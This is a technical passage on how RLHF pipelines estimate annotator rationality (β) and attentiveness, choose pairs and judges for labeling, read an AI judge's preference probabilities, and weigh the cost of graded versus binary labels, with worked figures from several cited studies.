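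*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides annotators into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, gives each group a β for each topic, and sets every group's β on the first topic to 1. Setting just one of these values would be enough to fix the scale, so setting all 14 adds an assumption that every group is equally consistent on that topic. If that assumption is false, the error will carry over into the estimates for other topics.

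A β also means little without its reward scale. In Freedman and colleagues' vaccine example, the symptom survey has a β of 0.36, so it would be right only 59% of the time when two outcomes differ by 1 in reward. It would be right 94% of the time when comparing the best and worst outcomes, which differ by 7.5. A developer who moves a β to another scale without adjusting it can make a poor judge appear to be a good one.

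If β can be negative, to allow for people who deliberately give wrong answers, the sign of the rewards is uncertain too, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β fits the data equally well. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* warns that a policy trained on the reversed rewards would pursue the opposite of what people want. A few gold questions or one trusted judge can settle which sign is correct.

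### Estimating how carefully users answer

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. Users know what they wanted, but a company can't easily give them gold questions. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one known to be better on average. If attentive people prefer the better model's answer a share μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

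1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

A user's attentiveness, η, ranges from 0 for someone who clicks at random, choosing each model half the time, to 1 for someone who is attentive. The developer can then train only on answers from users with a high estimated η. This removes people who add random errors without selecting against those whose errors become more common as the options get closer in quality.

A user's choices can't separate attentiveness from the difference between the models, just as they can't separate β from the reward scale. In Cai and Li's example, a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 behaves exactly like a user with attentiveness 0.2 and μ = 1. They suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples. With 50 labels and a true μ of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.07, which is large when μ is only 0.1 from an even split. A developer would need a larger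 difference between the models or several hundred expert labels. It also takes about 100 comparisons from each user to distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one.

Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that the better model has the same advantage for every user. Under that assumption, someone who mostly asks simple questions, which both models answer well, would look inattentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or accounting for the prompts when the assumption doesn't hold.

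Estimates of β can be unfair in a similar way. Suppose someone has firm, consistent preferences but disagrees with the majority on 40% of pairs, and the reward model assigns each pair a reward gap of 1. The learner would give this person a β of about 0.4, as if they were careless. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated rationality could correlate with education, seniority or cultural background, leading the learner to consult some groups less often. They recommend auditing the estimates and setting fairness constraints on who gets asked. Checking whether a person contradicts themselves on pairs with wide gaps would also help distinguish noise from minority preferences.

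### Choosing the pair and the judge together

*Dual Active Learning* assigns pairs to judges automatically. After each answer, it re-estimates the reward weights and looks for the pair and judge whose next label would most increase the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, the measure of precision described earlier.

A new label multiplies the determinant by 1 + β²p(1 − p)V, where V is the variance of the current estimate of the pair's gap. The learner therefore looks for pairs whose gap estimates have high variance, and for judges whose answers would be informative at those gaps. If the pair is fixed, the best judge has a β near 2.4/Δ. If the learner can choose the pair too, and has near-ties that test every feature, it will usually give a near-tie to the sharpest judge, because β²p(1 − p) is then close to β²/4.

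The paper proves that the most rational judge isn't necessarily the most informative one, and suggests that a developer training a model on legal questions should therefore consult people other than lawyers. The theorem doesn't support that suggestion by itself, because it assumes that all judges perceive the same gap between answers and differ only in β. Someone without legal training may not notice that an answer misstates the law.

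In a simulation with 20 judges whose βs lay between 0 and 2, each method selected 1,000 labels from 10,000 candidate pairs:

| What the method chose | Average error in the reward weights |
|---|---|
| Pair and judge | 1.25 |
| Pair only, with a random judge | 1.48 |
| Judge only, with a random pair | 2.16 |
| Neither | 3.30 |

Choosing the pair well mattered more than choosing the judge well, though doing both was best. Policies also improved when the range of β widened from 0–1 to 0–3. The researchers credit the greater choice of judges, but the wider range also contains sharper judges, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

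They repeated the comparison on PRISM, the dataset of human ratings on a scale of about 100 points. The reward model trained by the full method selected answers that people had rated 69.7 on average, against 68.7 for random selection and 69.3 for choosing only the judge. With larger batches of labels, the advantage over random selection was 0.5 points. The gain is statistically clear but small, and a developer would have to weigh it against the work of estimating a β for every group and topic.

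The method also measures its budget in labels instead of dollars. Dividing each combination's gain by the judge's price would correct this, and in the earlier cost example the expert would then get only the close pairs. The method still worked well when the β used to choose pairs and judges was wrong, but the researchers only tested values that were too high.

### Cheaper ways to learn magnitude

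A developer who already employs sharp judges has several ways to learn more about magnitude from them. The next table compares the costs of measuring a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, at the earlier prices:

| Method | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 judge names the better answer | 509 | $509 |
| β = 5 judge names the better answer | 602 | $6,020 |
| β = 5 judge compares each answer with one halfway between them | 228 | $2,280 |
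| β = 5 judge says "slightly" or "much" better, with the boundary at a gap of 1 | 16 | $160 |

Giving the expert closer pairs reduces the cost by more than half, but for a single pair that doesn't make up for a tenfold difference in price. The expert becomes better value when the halfway answer also helps measure many other gaps, as it would in a reward model with shared features. If the expert charged only twice as much as the cheaper judge, using the halfway answer would be the better choice even for a single pair.

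Graded ratings are the cheapest method in this example, even though the expert provides all of them. The figure is for the best case, where the gap falls exactly on a known boundary, but the cost would have to triple before the noisier judge became competitive. Judges could also state how confident they are, but the learner would then have to check what each person means by "80% sure".

When several people have already labeled a pair, keeping their individual votes requires only extra storage. Recording who cast each vote is just as important, because otherwise the learner can't estimate any judge's β. A developer should do both before hiring judges for their noise.

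### Reading an AI judge's probabilities

A language model acting as a judge can reveal the strength of its preference without being noisy, because it calculates a probability for "A" and for "B" before it writes either one. Most developers who use the verdict keep only the winner, which, like a perfect human judge's vote, doesn't show how strong the preference is. If they can read the probabilities, they can get the log odds from a single query.

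Suppose an AI judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 and gives A a probability of 73%. The log odds are 1, so the gap is 1. Estimating the gap from sampled verdicts instead would take 509 queries to reach a standard error of 0.1. A developer could give the judge exactly the desired amount of graded noise by changing the temperature at which it samples verdicts, but reading the probability makes that unnecessary.

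An AI judge's probability is useful only if it reflects how much better one answer is, and the judge may be overconfident. If it doubles all its log odds, the developer can correct them with one scaling factor, estimated on pairs that many people have labeled. If it is overconfident about code but not about medical advice, one factor won't be enough. A bias toward the answer shown first is easier to remove when it adds the same amount to the log odds every time, because the developer can average the results from both orders. With a true gap of 1 and a bias of 0.5, the log odds in favor of A are 1.5 when A comes first and 0.5 when B does, which average to 1.

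A model that writes out its reasoning first may commit to one answer before it reaches its verdict, so its final probability can be near 0 or 1 even for a close pair. Running the judge several times and counting its verdicts would recover some of the lost information, but it would take more queries.

Xu and colleagues use a similar count to decide which pairs people should check. Their model answers each reasoning problem several times. It labels its most common answer as better than its least common one and keeps that label if the common answer appears often enough. People check the least consistent cases. They also check consistent cases that look unlike problems the model has already solved correctly, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. The method raised accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K by an average of 13 percentage points over the original models. At the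 end of training, it was 4 to 8 points ahead of the strongest alternative across the benchmarks.

Their theorem gives an idea of what cheap AI labels could add. With N₀ clean labels and N₁ AI labels that are wrong at a rate ε, the guarantee on the policy's shortfall improves by a factor of at least

√(1 + N₁(1 − 2ε)²/N₀)

Adding 9,000 AI labels with 20% errors to 1,000 clean ones gives a factor of about 2.1. But the theorem assumes the errors are random. If the AI judge makes the same mistake on every problem of a certain kind, more labels will reinforce that mistake. Human checks are therefore most valuable where the AI judge might be consistently wrong, and those cases can't be identified from the judge's own confidence.

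### Adding errors to a good judge's answers

None of this is a reason to corrupt good labels. Random flips don't depend on the size of the gap, so they can only reduce the information in the labels, as the earlier bound showed, and the loss can be large. At a gap of 1, randomly reversing 27% of the answers of a judge with β = 5 makes the labels look like those of a judge with β = 1. But it cuts the information in each label from 0.166 units to about 0.0012, compared with 0.197 for a label from the judge with β = 1.

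Flipping some of a judge's labels can appear to help because it stops a reward model's margins from growing without limit. If a developer reverses 10% of a perfect judge's answers and the model can adjust each pair separately, every margin settles at log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, given enough labels per pair. That may make training more stable, but it gives a spelling correction the same margin as a life-saving one. A penalty on large scores would provide the same stability without damaging the labels.

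Asking a good judge to decide faster is different, because it may produce graded errors. In the drift-diffusion model, lowering the threshold for deciding lowers β and shortens the decision. At a gap of 1, lowering β from 5 to 1 cuts the average decision time from 2.5 units to 0.23 and raises the information per unit of time from 0.07 to 0.85. The hurried judge provides at least as much information per unit of time at every gap, including an exact tie, where both judges provide 1 unit.

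Including reading time changes the result. If reading the two answers takes one unit of time, the hurried judge provides 0.20 units of information per unit of time at a tie, and the careful judge provides 0.86. At a gap of 1, the hurried judge still provides more, 0.16 compared with 0.05. Quick decisions therefore suit short answers with clear differences. With long answers, a hurried judge may also skip the checks that would reveal a factual error and rely on length or formatting instead, which would replace useful noise with bias.
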